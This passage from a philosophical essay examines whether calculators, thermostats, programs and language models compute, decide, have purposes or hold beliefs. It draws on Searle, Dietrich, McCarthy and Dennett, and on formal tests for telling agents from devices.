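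The philosopher Robert Cummins gives the observer a smaller part. In *Interpretational Semantics*, he holds that a machine adds if some way of matching its key presses and displays to numbers makes its behaviour fit addition. If g is the function that takes the machine from key presses x to a display y, and I is the matching, then

g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

To add, a calculator has to produce the display for the sum when someone presses the keys for two numbers. A matching of keys and displays to numbers has to exist, but nobody has to have thought of it. If someone crossed the display wires so that 2 + 3 showed "2", we would say that the display was wrong but the machine still added. This makes sense only if the state behind the display stands for five because of its role in the machine's workings, whatever the shape on the screen means to us.

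Cummins can also separate the calculator from the rock. On his account, to compute is to execute the steps of a program, so planets stay in their orbits without computing them. But his condition allows one machine to do several kinds of arithmetic. If we read every number n as 10ⁿ, a machine that is given 2 and 3 and returns 5 has multiplied 100 by 1,000 and got 100,000, with no change inside it. It is a fact about the machine that its states fit addition under one reading and multiplication under another, but which operation it performs for us depends on how we use it.

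Searle can therefore accept that Cal calculates, in the way that a banknote is money, and still reject the syllogism. He would say that calculating is thinking when a person does it in her head, but not when it consists in other people's interpretation of a circuit. If he is right, a machine's arithmetic is not evidence either way about whether it thinks. The machine could still have thoughts of its own for some other reason.

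Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related doubt in his notes on the foundations of mathematics. He asked whether a calculating machine calculates, and imagined one that came into existence by accident, where an animal pressed its keys by walking over it. On Cummins's condition, that machine could still add. Wittgenstein's remarks on other machines suggest why he hesitated. Raleigh's *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* discusses one of these machines, a pianola, which plays a tune from holes punched in a roll of paper. If the pianola is in bad condition, the same holes produce hisses and bangs. An explanation of how the mechanism works would account for the bangs as well as the notes, so it can't establish which of them is correct.

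The Sinclair, for example, gave 0 as the answer to 10 to the power 1.99996. The chip carried out its program perfectly, and the answer is wrong only by the standards of the arithmetic that people built it to do. As Raleigh explains, Wittgenstein thought that even a complete account of the mechanisms in a person's head would leave the same question open about that person. A neuroscientist could trace every step by which someone reached 381 for 17 × 23 without finding anything in the brain that marks the answer as a mistake.

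### Two ways to multiply

Two devices can also give the same answer to every problem by different procedures. Dietrich describes one that multiplies 4 by 7 by adding up four sevens, and another that stores a table of products and finds the entry in row 4, column 7. He counts only the first as a multiplier. The second does compute, but it executes a lookup procedure. Someone had to work out 4 × 7 before putting it in the table, so building the second device requires a device like the first. The table is also limited to what its builders put in. To cover every pair of whole numbers of up to eight digits, it would need 10¹⁶ entries, while repeated addition needs only enough memory to hold the digits.

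Dietrich expects the reply that every real device has finite memory, so a large enough table could match the first device on every problem that device can handle. He answers that we have little reason to say something computes a function unless we have some idea how it does so. Using the table to multiply doesn't show that the table multiplies, just as using a calculator as a doorstop doesn't make it a doorstop. He grants that if two devices took the same time, gave off the same heat and couldn't be opened, we would find it irresistible to say that both multiply.

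If Cummins's condition for addition were extended to multiplication, the table would meet it, because the condition requires only correct answers. Most of us know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 and use such facts as steps in longer multiplications, so Dietrich's distinction is clearest when the whole answer comes from storage. Rapaport's extreme example is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, a "calculator" he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He is inclined to deny that the cardboard thinks even minimally, and suspects that the boundary lies between devices that execute programs and things that merely have writing on them.

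The same difference matters for deciding. It separates Samuel's checkers program from the machine that only stored its moves, and it can show up when circumstances change. Two insurance companies might automate their claims. For each claim, one company's system estimates the cost of paying, investigating and refusing, and selects the cheapest option. The other company's system looks up the answer in a table copied from the first system's results last year. The two systems give the same answer for every claim until investigators double their fees. The first system then sends fewer claims for investigation, while the second continues as before until someone fills in a new table.

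The change in fees shows that only the first system decides in Moor's broad sense. Inspecting the internal workings of the two systems would also have shown this, but neither test would settle whether either system forms an intention.

### If the outcome is fixed

A critic can accept this difference and still say that neither system decides anything, because its program and input fix what it will do. Ada Lovelace came close to this objection in 1843, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was writing about originality, but the complaint that computers can only do what we tell them comes from her remark.

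If the complaint is that programs are predictable, Rapaport replies that they often surprise people. On many calculators, entering a number, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly gives the number's successive powers, though the manual often doesn't mention it. This is weak evidence, because a result can be fixed and still surprise us. If the complaint is that machines are limited to what their make-up allows, he answers, "So are we!" This comparison with people has more force, and Dietrich uses it to argue that nobody decides.

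Dietrich starts from the hypothesis that cognition is the computation of functions, which he calls computationalism. He argues only that it has consequences people may not like, not that it is true. He says that deciding, as ordinarily understood, involves an act of will. For example, he can work on his paper or watch football on television. Football would be more fun, but he has duties to his career and has made promises to other people, and when he adds everything up, working on the paper scores higher. On the ordinary view, he must still willfully choose to work, because seeing which option has the highest score doesn't force him to take it.

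In a program, the order in which the system computes its functions is the control flow. In a simple sequence, computing one function is always enough to start the next. A branching function B makes the next step depend on a condition c:

B(c) = f₁ if c is true, and f₂ if c is false.

For Dietrich, c is "my duties outweigh my desire for fun", f₁ is the first step of working on the paper, and f₂ is the first step of watching football. His state at the time determines whether c is true, and that determines which function the system automatically carries out next. Apart from any random events, a program's initial state fixes which branches it takes, however many there are, so the will has no role. If human minds work like this, then "humans do not choose, they merely compute".

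Dietrich also tries to explain decisions that are a struggle. He supposes that two goals can interfere with the branch itself. Suppose his duties weigh 7 and his desire for fun weighs 5. The football goal makes the system lower duty's weight by 3 whenever duty is ahead, and the writing goal makes it raise that weight by 3 whenever duty is behind. The system tries again after each change, so duty goes from 7 to 4, back to 7, and so on until an emergency routine interrupts the loop, perhaps after a million rounds. In the worst cases, the routine may have to flip a coin. Dietrich thinks that, from the inside, this could feel like agonising over what to do and finally exercising one's will.

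He also considers someone who ranks fun above duty but works anyway. He answers that if the branching procedure explains that person's behaviour, then the person did not rank fun higher. This answer saves the theory from the counterexample, but any action could then show what someone had ranked highest.

Dietrich's conclusion depends on his account of the ordinary view as well as on computationalism. He says that if people do make decisions in the ordinary way, computationalism is false. Searle would rather give up computationalism. He holds that there is a gap between a person's reasons and her action. Even after she has decided, she still has to act, and her beliefs, desires and rules are not enough to cause the action. Searle and Dietrich largely agree about what deciding would require but disagree about whether people do it.

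Compatibilists reject this shared requirement. They hold that a choice can be real even if prior causes fixed it, as long as they fixed it in the right way. Dietrich works on his paper because his duties outweigh his desire for fun, and if those duties had been weaker, he would have watched the football. His weighing of the options helps cause what he does. By contrast, someone whose television is broken will miss the match whatever he would have preferred.

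An outcome can also be fixed before anyone has reached it. The Sinclair can take nearly two minutes to search for an angle. The result is settled as soon as someone presses the keys, but the chip still has to do the search. Similarly, a person can be undecided about what to do even if an observer who knew everything about her brain could predict her decision.

In a note, Dietrich dismisses readers who treat his argument as one more case for determinism and answer it with a defence of free will. He says he wants to explain cognition scientifically, not to save "some cherished notion of human agency". But a compatibilist can accept his branching functions without adding a will, and say that deciding consists of some of them. Dietrich himself distinguishes working on his paper from breathing, and explains the difference by the kinds of procedure involved. Much of their remaining disagreement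 is over whether to call the kind involved in working on the paper deciding.

A critic might object that a program, unlike a person, has an author who arranged its responses. That may affect who deserves credit or blame, but it doesn't change whether an evaluation produced the output. Dietrich treats the two cases alike, allowing either a programmer or evolution to specify a procedure. Still, the compatibilist reply shows only that having causes doesn't prevent something from deciding. It doesn't show that a program decides, since causes also determine when a falling rock will land, and nobody thinks the rock decides that.

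### Adding randomness

Making an output random instead of fixed is not enough to make it a decision. Suppose the checkers program rolls a die in the position where move B is worth 3 and move C is worth 1, and plays C on a six and B otherwise. Its move is no longer fixed, but the die has only weakened the connection between the evaluation and the move. When the program plays C, nothing about the position explains why it did so this time and not the last.

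Sampling in a language model works similarly. If the model weighs anything about a job offer, it does so when computing the probabilities, including those for any intermediate steps it writes out. The draw then selects a token using only those probabilities and a random number. In most software, even the random numbers come from a fixed procedure, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value. It would be strange if whether a model decides or merely calculates depended on sampling being switched on.

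Randomness doesn't rule out deciding either. A shopper who tosses a coin to choose between two identical cans of soup has decided to choose that way, and a program that breaks ties at random has still evaluated its options. Moor observed that computers are not limited to random, fixed or arbitrary decisions, and gave the checkers program as his example. Being able to predict that the program will choose B doesn't make its choice arbitrary.

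### Decisions nobody notices

Someone who gives up the argument from determinism may still insist that deciding has to be conscious. Moor replies that human decisions often aren't. We decide what to eat or wear without knowing why, and companies spend a great deal to find out what influences us without our noticing. A driver in heavy traffic can make many complex decisions while thinking about something else, and may not realise he made any unless he reflects on it later. Moor concludes that consciousness is not essential to deciding, since our awareness of our own deciding ranges from full to none.

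His example of the driver is stronger than that of the shopper. Someone who can't say why he bought a particular brand is unaware of a cause, but he still knows that he decided to buy it. An opponent could say that much of the driver's driving is habit and involves no decisions, like unlocking the same office door every morning. That objection fits his steady braking better than his pulling out to pass a bus after comparing the gap in the next lane with the wait behind it.

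The driver is also a conscious person who could have paid attention to what he was doing. On Searle's account of following a rule, a visitor to Britain who has got used to driving on the left no longer has to think about the rule, but it must be the sort of thing he could become conscious of. Moor's examples show that a particular decision can go unnoticed, but they don't rule out a requirement like this, because they don't show that something that is never conscious of anything can decide.

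This weaker requirement might well exclude calculators and checkers programs, but only because they lack consciousness, and it would also exclude an unconscious machine that didn't compute. Computing does not by itself rule out deciding, unless we are also prepared to say that people would not decide if their brains turned out to compute. But computing is not enough for deciding, since the calculator computes 391 without selecting any course of action, and a person who does the same calculation on paper hasn't yet decided anything.

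## Thermostats, and ascribing beliefs and goals to machines

People easily describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 °C, because it acts on the room it measures. It is also so simple that nobody suspects it of hidden complexity, which makes it a good test for theories of purpose and belief. If a theory implies that a thermostat has either, it probably implies the same of many other machines. Anyone whose theory excludes thermostats has to specify what they lack. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry discussed thermostats and steam-engine governors in connection with purpose as early as 1917.

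### Purpose as feedback

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the best-known attempt to define purpose for machines to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. The predictor had to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the gap between how things are and a goal.

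Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, start with an object's inputs and outputs, which an observer can measure. They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and call it active if the object itself supplies the energy. They call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition. A clock does not, even though people make clocks for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position.

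The torpedo steers by negative feedback, correcting its course according to the size of its error at each moment. Rosenblueth and colleagues never mention thermostats, but a thermostat with its heater works the same way, except that its target is a temperature instead of a ship. They thought that people also use negative feedback. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses the purpose but not the particular muscle movements, and her arm corrects itself on the way. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine with badly adjusted feedback overshoots its target in much the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues had so far found no difference in kind between the behaviour of machines and that of living things, though the two differ greatly in materials and structure.

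Their definition is looser than it looks. They say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but they also class a snake's strike as purposeful, though it is too fast for the snake to correct its aim. The definition therefore depends largely on the phrase "may be interpreted".

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that definitions like these let too many things count as purposeful. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that even a perfectly still object "behaves" under these definitions if other things move around it. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the dispute centred on his claim that purpose is superfluous here, because ordinary causes already explain what the machines do. For example, a strip of metal in the thermostat cools, bends and closes a switch, which turns on the heater. But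 this argument would also make purpose superfluous in people, who do have purposes, because nerves and muscles explain the movement of an arm in the same way.

Taylor's better argument was that it is hard to identify a lifeless thing's goal without tacitly relying on a human one. Suppose the feedback from a thermostat in a hall keeps the hall at about 20 °C, keeps the bedroom at about 17 °C because one boiler heats the whole house, and stops a metal strip inside the thermostat from bending past a certain point. If the mechanism alone determines which of these three conditions is the goal, it is the state of the strip, but people don't buy thermostats to control a metal strip. We say that the goal is a warm hall because the householder wants a warm hall.

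*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* adds that Rosenblueth and colleagues confused the purpose a designer has for a device with the purpose an observer finds in its behaviour. They called roulette purposeless, though a roulette wheel that didn't produce random numbers would be a costly failure.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to the earlier paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and controls did the driving instead of a human. It may make no difference to predicting the car's path. But Taylor, in a second paper, held that purpose requires a desire for some result and a belief, possibly unconscious, that the behaviour will bring it about. The human driver has both, while on Taylor's view the sensors and controls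 have neither.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe beliefs as well as a goal to the thermostat. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) sets two tests for ascribing a belief or any other mental quality to a machine. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

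McCarthy lists several criteria for judging whether a set of beliefs suits a machine. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and include the obvious consequences of one another. They should change sensibly over time, with new ones coming from observation, messages or earlier beliefs. The beliefs and the machine's goals should together account for what it does. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need, so we ascribe none to a stone.

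McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on at one degree below the set temperature and off at one degree above it. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, "The room should be ok". When it believes that the room is too cold, it sends the furnace a message. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It doesn't need the concept of being too cold to believe that the room is too cold, because the words used to state that belief belong to our language.

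These beliefs meet the criteria because they are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves the goal. McCarthy concedes that ascribing them is of little use for understanding one simple thermostat, whose workings anyone can follow without them. It is more useful for understanding thermostats in general, because one that uses a metal strip and one that uses a microchip work very differently, but we can ascribe the same three beliefs to both.

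He also describes a time when his own house was too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. He found that a controller was trying to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs gave him a list of things to check, but a plumber would have had the same list by asking whether a sensor was wrong or a valve was stuck.

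Complexity alone doesn't give a system beliefs. McCarthy notes that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to say what a car believes or wants.

His paper also discusses intention, which practical deciding requires. He suggests that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. The thermostat's three beliefs are all about the room, not about what the thermostat will do or could do instead. So even on this generous account, the thermostat has beliefs and a goal but does not clearly have an intention.

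### Searle's objection

Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three, namely that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was just right, according to a passage from one of Searle's books reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). Searle called this his favourite among the exaggerated claims people make for computers. *Reading McDermott* (Akman, 2003), a book review, suggests that McCarthy was perhaps half joking. McCarthy admitted to being somewhat provocative, but he maintained that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate.

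In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) accepts that people say such things as "The thermostat perceives changes in the temperature." He explains that tools serve our purposes, so we naturally describe them in the mental vocabulary we use for ourselves. He considers this a metaphor from which we can't infer anything about what the tool is like. For Searle, a thermostat differs from a person in kind, not just in degree. He says that an adding machine has no understanding at all, rather than a partial understanding like his own of German.

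He also thinks that a science of the mind should start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and explain what makes the difference. McCarthy's way of talking attributes beliefs to both, so it leaves out that difference. Human beliefs can also be strong or weak, anxious or dogmatic, and nothing about a thermostat corresponds to these qualities.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answers that Searle had misunderstood him and that he did not hold that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He would therefore not ascribe beliefs to Hauser's calculator, which Hauser says thinks because it calculates. On his view, a system has beliefs only if ascribing them, within the criteria, is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, a parent might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat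 will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. The child can then predict that the furnace will shut off, without knowing anything about metal strips.

McCarthy compares the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. We would never have needed numbers if every set had at most one member, but a theory of numbers works better with 0 and 1 in it. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) likens a stone to 0 and the thermostat to 1. The comparison gives a good reason for a theory of belief to cover very simple cases, but it doesn't establish that the thermostat has beliefs. Searle would say that it has none, like the stone.

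### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had reached similar views in 1971. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's physical state. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed. Anyone who has set an alarm clock can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires give it reason to do.

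Suppose a chess player uses the intentional stance to predict a computer's next move after leaving her queen undefended. She assumes that the program is rational. She reasons that it ought to believe it can take the queen without losing anything, because it has access to the board, and that it ought to want to win, because that is its purpose. So she predicts that it will take her queen. She doesn't need to trace the program's calculations, which she couldn't have done in time. McCarthy agreed with the general approach but thought that Dennett overestimated the chess programs of the time, because they had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general.

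The same steps work for a thermostat. It ought to believe that the room is at 18.7 °C, it wants 20 °C, and the rational thing to do is to turn on the heat. But the rule "on at 19.5, off at 20.5" gives that prediction more directly. Together with the one fact that the device stores, the rule also predicts whether the heater is on at exactly 20 °C. McCarthy's three beliefs can't predict this, because the thermostat believes that the room is OK in either case. The intentional stance also invites pointless questions, such as whether the thermostat is in the mood to work today. The thermostat is therefore a limiting case, in which the stance applies but a simpler description makes the same predictions and slightly more.

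In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett considers what would make the thermostat less trivial. The control unit of a simple thermostat could regulate the level of water in a tank if someone swapped the temperature sensor for a float and the heater for a pump. The unit itself would not change, so nothing inside it makes its state a belief about temperature. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat a camera that can detect people huddled and shivering, a way of being told how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. If someone then attached it to a water tank, these additions would not suit the new task. The more ways a system has of registering a thing and responding to it, the fewer other things its states could be about.

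Akman quotes a related view from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, that if symbols denote anything, it is because the right kind of causal chains connect them to the things they denote. Dennett saw no particular point in the series at which the thermostat would start to have real beliefs, because he thought having beliefs was a matter of degree, all the way up to people. Searle could accept every added connection and still say that the thermostat has no beliefs at all.

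### Is it only in the eye of the observer?

If something has beliefs whenever it is useful to say so, whether it has them seems to depend on who is describing it. McCarthy's wording raises this problem because it refers to what "someone" knows. The child needs to say that the thermostat thinks the room is hot, and the engineer doesn't. A being that knew the position of every particle could predict what people do without mentioning beliefs, but it would be absurd to conclude that people therefore have none.

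Dennett replies that such a being would miss something real. Suppose a man phones his wife to say he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. An ordinary listener predicts a car with two people in it will soon pull up outside. The being that knows the particles can predict this too, after an enormous calculation. But it would have no idea why the listener could predict it so easily, or why the outcome would have been the same if the husband had taken another road, driven another car, or sent a text message instead.

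Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) makes the point with pictures made of black and white dots. Listing the dots of a 900-dot grid one by one takes 900 bits (binary digits). If the dots form regular vertical bars except for nine flipped at random, a much shorter description is enough: the rule for the bars plus the positions of the nine exceptions, which take ten bits each, or 90 bits in total. If half the dots are flipped at random, the bars disappear and no such rule shortens the description. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, whether or not anyone has found it. Observers differ in which patterns they notice or care about, but whether a grid can be compressed doesn't depend on them.

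This only partly answers the charge that agency is merely a matter of convenience. An observer who can tolerate more errors may settle for a simpler pattern, and Dennett accepts that two people could describe the same behaviour by different patterns with nothing further to settle which is correct. A thermostat's behaviour also has a real pattern, but a rule with two temperatures captures it, so the existence of a pattern is no reason to call it a pattern of belief. That requires comparing descriptions, and researchers have since tried to make the comparison exact. Searle's objection also still stands, because he denied that a regularity in behaviour amounts to having a belief, not that talk of beliefs could pick out regularities.

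### The thermostat as a website

Imagine a website called Google Thermostat Maps. A user types in the temperature of her room and whether the heater is on, and the site displays what the heater should do. If T is the temperature in °C and h is the heater's present state, the site computes

f(T, h) = on, if T is 19.5 or less
f(T, h) = off, if T is 20.5 or more
f(T, h) = h, otherwise.

The thermostat on the wall computes exactly the same function. Yet few people would say that the website wants the room to be warm.

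The two behave differently when something disturbs the room. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 19.4 °C, the thermostat turns on the heater and the room warms up again. The website does nothing until the user types 19.4, and it then answers "on" whether or not the number came from a real room. If she reads the answer but doesn't turn on the heater, the room stays cold.

Now suppose she reads a thermometer every minute, types the reading into the website and sets the heater according to the result. The room's temperature stays about as steady as it would with a thermostat. She, the website and the heater form a feedback system in which she only passes signals between the devices.

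The computation is the same in each case, so it can't explain why the thermostat seems more like an agent than the website does. If the thermostat has a goal, as Rosenblueth and colleagues defined it, that is because of how its input and output connect to the room. This doesn't settle whether the goal is the thermostat's own.

A route planner decides in Moor's broad sense whether or not anyone drives the route. A system can evaluate options without being connected to the world, and vice versa.

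In people, having a belief about something and being able to act on it usually go together, but not always. A heating engineer who advises a customer by telephone can't affect the room if the line goes dead, but she still believes that it is cold. McCarthy would likewise still say that his thermostat knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. The website lacks a sensor as well as control of the heating.

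A language model that only gives advice is connected to the world much as the website is. A user who asks whether to take a job supplies the facts, and the model cannot read the contract she forgot to mention or find out whether she resigned. If she comes back a month later and types that the job is awful, her report changes the model's next answer. This is a feedback loop, but it depends on her coming back, which she may never do. By the 1943 standard, such a model does not pursue a goal for her career.

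Whether the model weighs the job against the alternatives while producing its advice depends on its computation, not on any of this, and that computation is far richer than the website's three lines. The model also has an indirect connection to jobs, because people who had worked in them wrote much of its training text. The website has no such connection to rooms. Whether the model's connection is the right kind of causal chain in McDermott's sense is open to dispute.

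Giving a model access to an email account changes its connection to the world without changing its parameters. So someone who says the model merely computed when it drafted a resignation letter, but decided when it sent one, must be talking about the whole system of model, harness and email account, not just the network. A user who resigns whenever the model advises it has given the model much the same power over her job, even if it has no tools.

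## Formal tests for telling an agent from a device

Two people can agree on everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Several groups of researchers have proposed tests meant to settle such cases by experiment or calculation. These tests are for agency, which is acting on one's surroundings in pursuit of a goal, rather than for deciding. A route planner decides in Moor's broad sense without acting on anything, and a torpedo can steer towards a ship without comparing options. Still, a test that separates agents from devices would show at least one place where a line between kinds of machine could be drawn.

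### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts as an agent any system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that relates a system's actions to what it observes. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

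Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

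and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Kenton and colleagues draw the situation as a causal diagram,

D → X → U

where D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square it ends up in, and U is whether it gets the cheese. An arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second.

They then add a variable for the rule behind each of these three: the mouse's policy for D, the slipperiness p for X, and the cheese's location q for U. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into its habits, the mouse has no chance to respond. If she changes q to 0.1 and keeps it there for many trials, the mouse can learn that going left now gives it the 0.7 chance. If it starts going left, she draws an arrow from q to the mouse's policy. This arrow points the opposite way from those in the first diagram, because here the consequences of an action help determine the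 policy.

More interventions show the mouse's goal. It will also change direction if the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25. But if she gives it cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up, it no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm that labels the decisions and goals in a system, and they prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always takes the action with the best expected result, which real mice and people don't always do.

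### The rewired heater

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat by imagining that the heater now cools the room. Suppose the room falls to 19.5 °C on a cold day. The thermostat switches the unit on as usual, but the room gets colder, so the thermostat leaves the unit on, even at 15 °C. The thermostat's policy hasn't changed, so it is not an agent by their definition.

A simple learning controller, by contrast, keeps two averages of the recent temperature change per minute, one with the unit on and one with it off. Every minute, it uses them to predict the temperature for each setting and selects the one that will bring the room closer to 20 °C. If the room normally gains 0.1 °C a minute with the unit on and loses 0.1 °C with it off, then at 19.4 °C the controller predicts 19.5 for "on" and 19.3 for "off", so it turns the unit on. After the rewiring, the room loses 0.3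 °C a minute with the unit on. Once the averages reflect this change, the controller predicts 19.1 for "on" and 19.3 for "off", so it turns the unit off.

The room keeps cooling because the house no longer has a heater. The controller still passes, since the test is whether its policy changes, not whether it succeeds. Passing doesn't take much complexity, as the controller would fit in a few lines of code. Its ability to adapt is also limited. If the electrician restored the heater that evening, the controller would leave it off unless a programmer had made it try both settings from time to time.

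A calculator affects the world only through its user. Suppose a shopkeeper used to order the number of boxes on the display but now orders twice as many. The calculator still displays 391 for 17 × 23, so it fails the test too.

The thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The policy usually stops changing when training ends, so it generally isn't an agent by itself, but the training process is. They believe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

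Whether to count the designers as part of the system depends on the question. They help explain why thermostats turn heaters on in cold rooms, but they are irrelevant to predicting what an installed thermostat will do after the rewiring, because they won't be there to change it. Including them also makes the test very easy to pass. The Sinclair's designers would have built a different chip if people had read its display differently, so the calculator and its designers together also form an agent. The test can distinguish one machine from another only if it is applied to the machine alone. Training is a harder case than design because a program does the adapting and a developer can leave it running.

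### Comparing the length of two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer tries to explain a system's behaviour in two ways from a record of its inputs and outputs. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever would best achieve it.

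In the most general version, a description that is L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. The observer multiplies the weight of each device description by the probability it gives to the recorded outputs, and adds up the results to get M_d. Doing the same for the agent descriptions gives M_g. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

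Suppose that one description of each type is much better than its rivals, and let L_d and L_g be their lengths, including the bits needed to correct any outputs they get wrong. The odds that the system is an agent are then roughly

2^(L_d − L_g) to 1.

The figures in this example are invented.

| System and record | Device description | Agent description | Odds of agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
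| Calculator doing multiplications | 16 bits | 20 bits | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Thermostat, ordinary winter | 20 bits | 21 bits | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Learning controller, ordinary winter | 20 bits | 21 bits | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Learning controller, heater rewired in January | 45 bits | 25 bits | About 1,000,000 to 1 | Over 99.99% |

For the calculator, the goal "make the display show the product" takes longer to state than the rule "multiply the two numbers" and predicts nothing more. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

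In an ordinary winter, the learning controller leaves much the same record as the thermostat, so the compression test gives the same result for both. After the rewiring, a device description has to include the old rule, the new rule and the time of the change. The goal of keeping the room near 20 °C covers both periods, with four more bits for the wrong outputs while the averages adjust. The test can therefore distinguish the controller from the thermostat, but only if the record includes something, such as the rewiring, that makes them behave differently.

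Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the next move depended on the last move and what was in the square ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path took about 26 bits to describe as a device's and 54 as an agent's, which favours a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path took about 26 bits as a device's and 16 as an agent's, which favours an agent by roughly 940 to one. The method still classified a path to the blue balloon as an agent's when it took 66 steps instead of the necessary 36. It gave random movement a 92% probability of being a device's.

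In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description took about 93 bits. An agent description with a single goal took 133, but one that allowed a change of goal took 44. So whether the triangle was classed as an agent or a device depended on which descriptions the observer started with. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids like this one.

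Kenton and colleagues raise two further problems. If a system makes only a single choice between two outputs, the description of its behaviour is already too short for specifying a goal to shorten it. The test is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock's effect happens to be the best possible.

Allowing any program to count as a device description creates a technical problem. The description can then contain a planning program and a goal, so an agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most about the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions for the computing time they need.

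The test also ignores how a system reaches its outputs, so compression is better evidence of how to predict a system than of whether it decides. Orseau and colleagues discuss the Go program AlphaGo, whose policy network, the part that proposes moves, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the same reasoning, a machine that only stores the moves of Samuel's checkers program would get the same result as the program itself when both make the same moves. Moor's broad sense separates the two, because only the program compares moves.

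### Modelling the world and comparing actions

Another approach is to specify what must go on inside an agent. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set three conditions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. The third condition requires only the ability, so people who sometimes fail to do what they think best can still meet it.

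Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Walking is good exercise but may leave her books wet, and the bus may be late. She has to use what she knows about the day twice, once to predict what will happen if she walks and once if she takes the bus. Adlam and colleagues describe this as copying her model of the day. Because nothing can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, they conclude that a purely quantum system could not be an agent in this sense.

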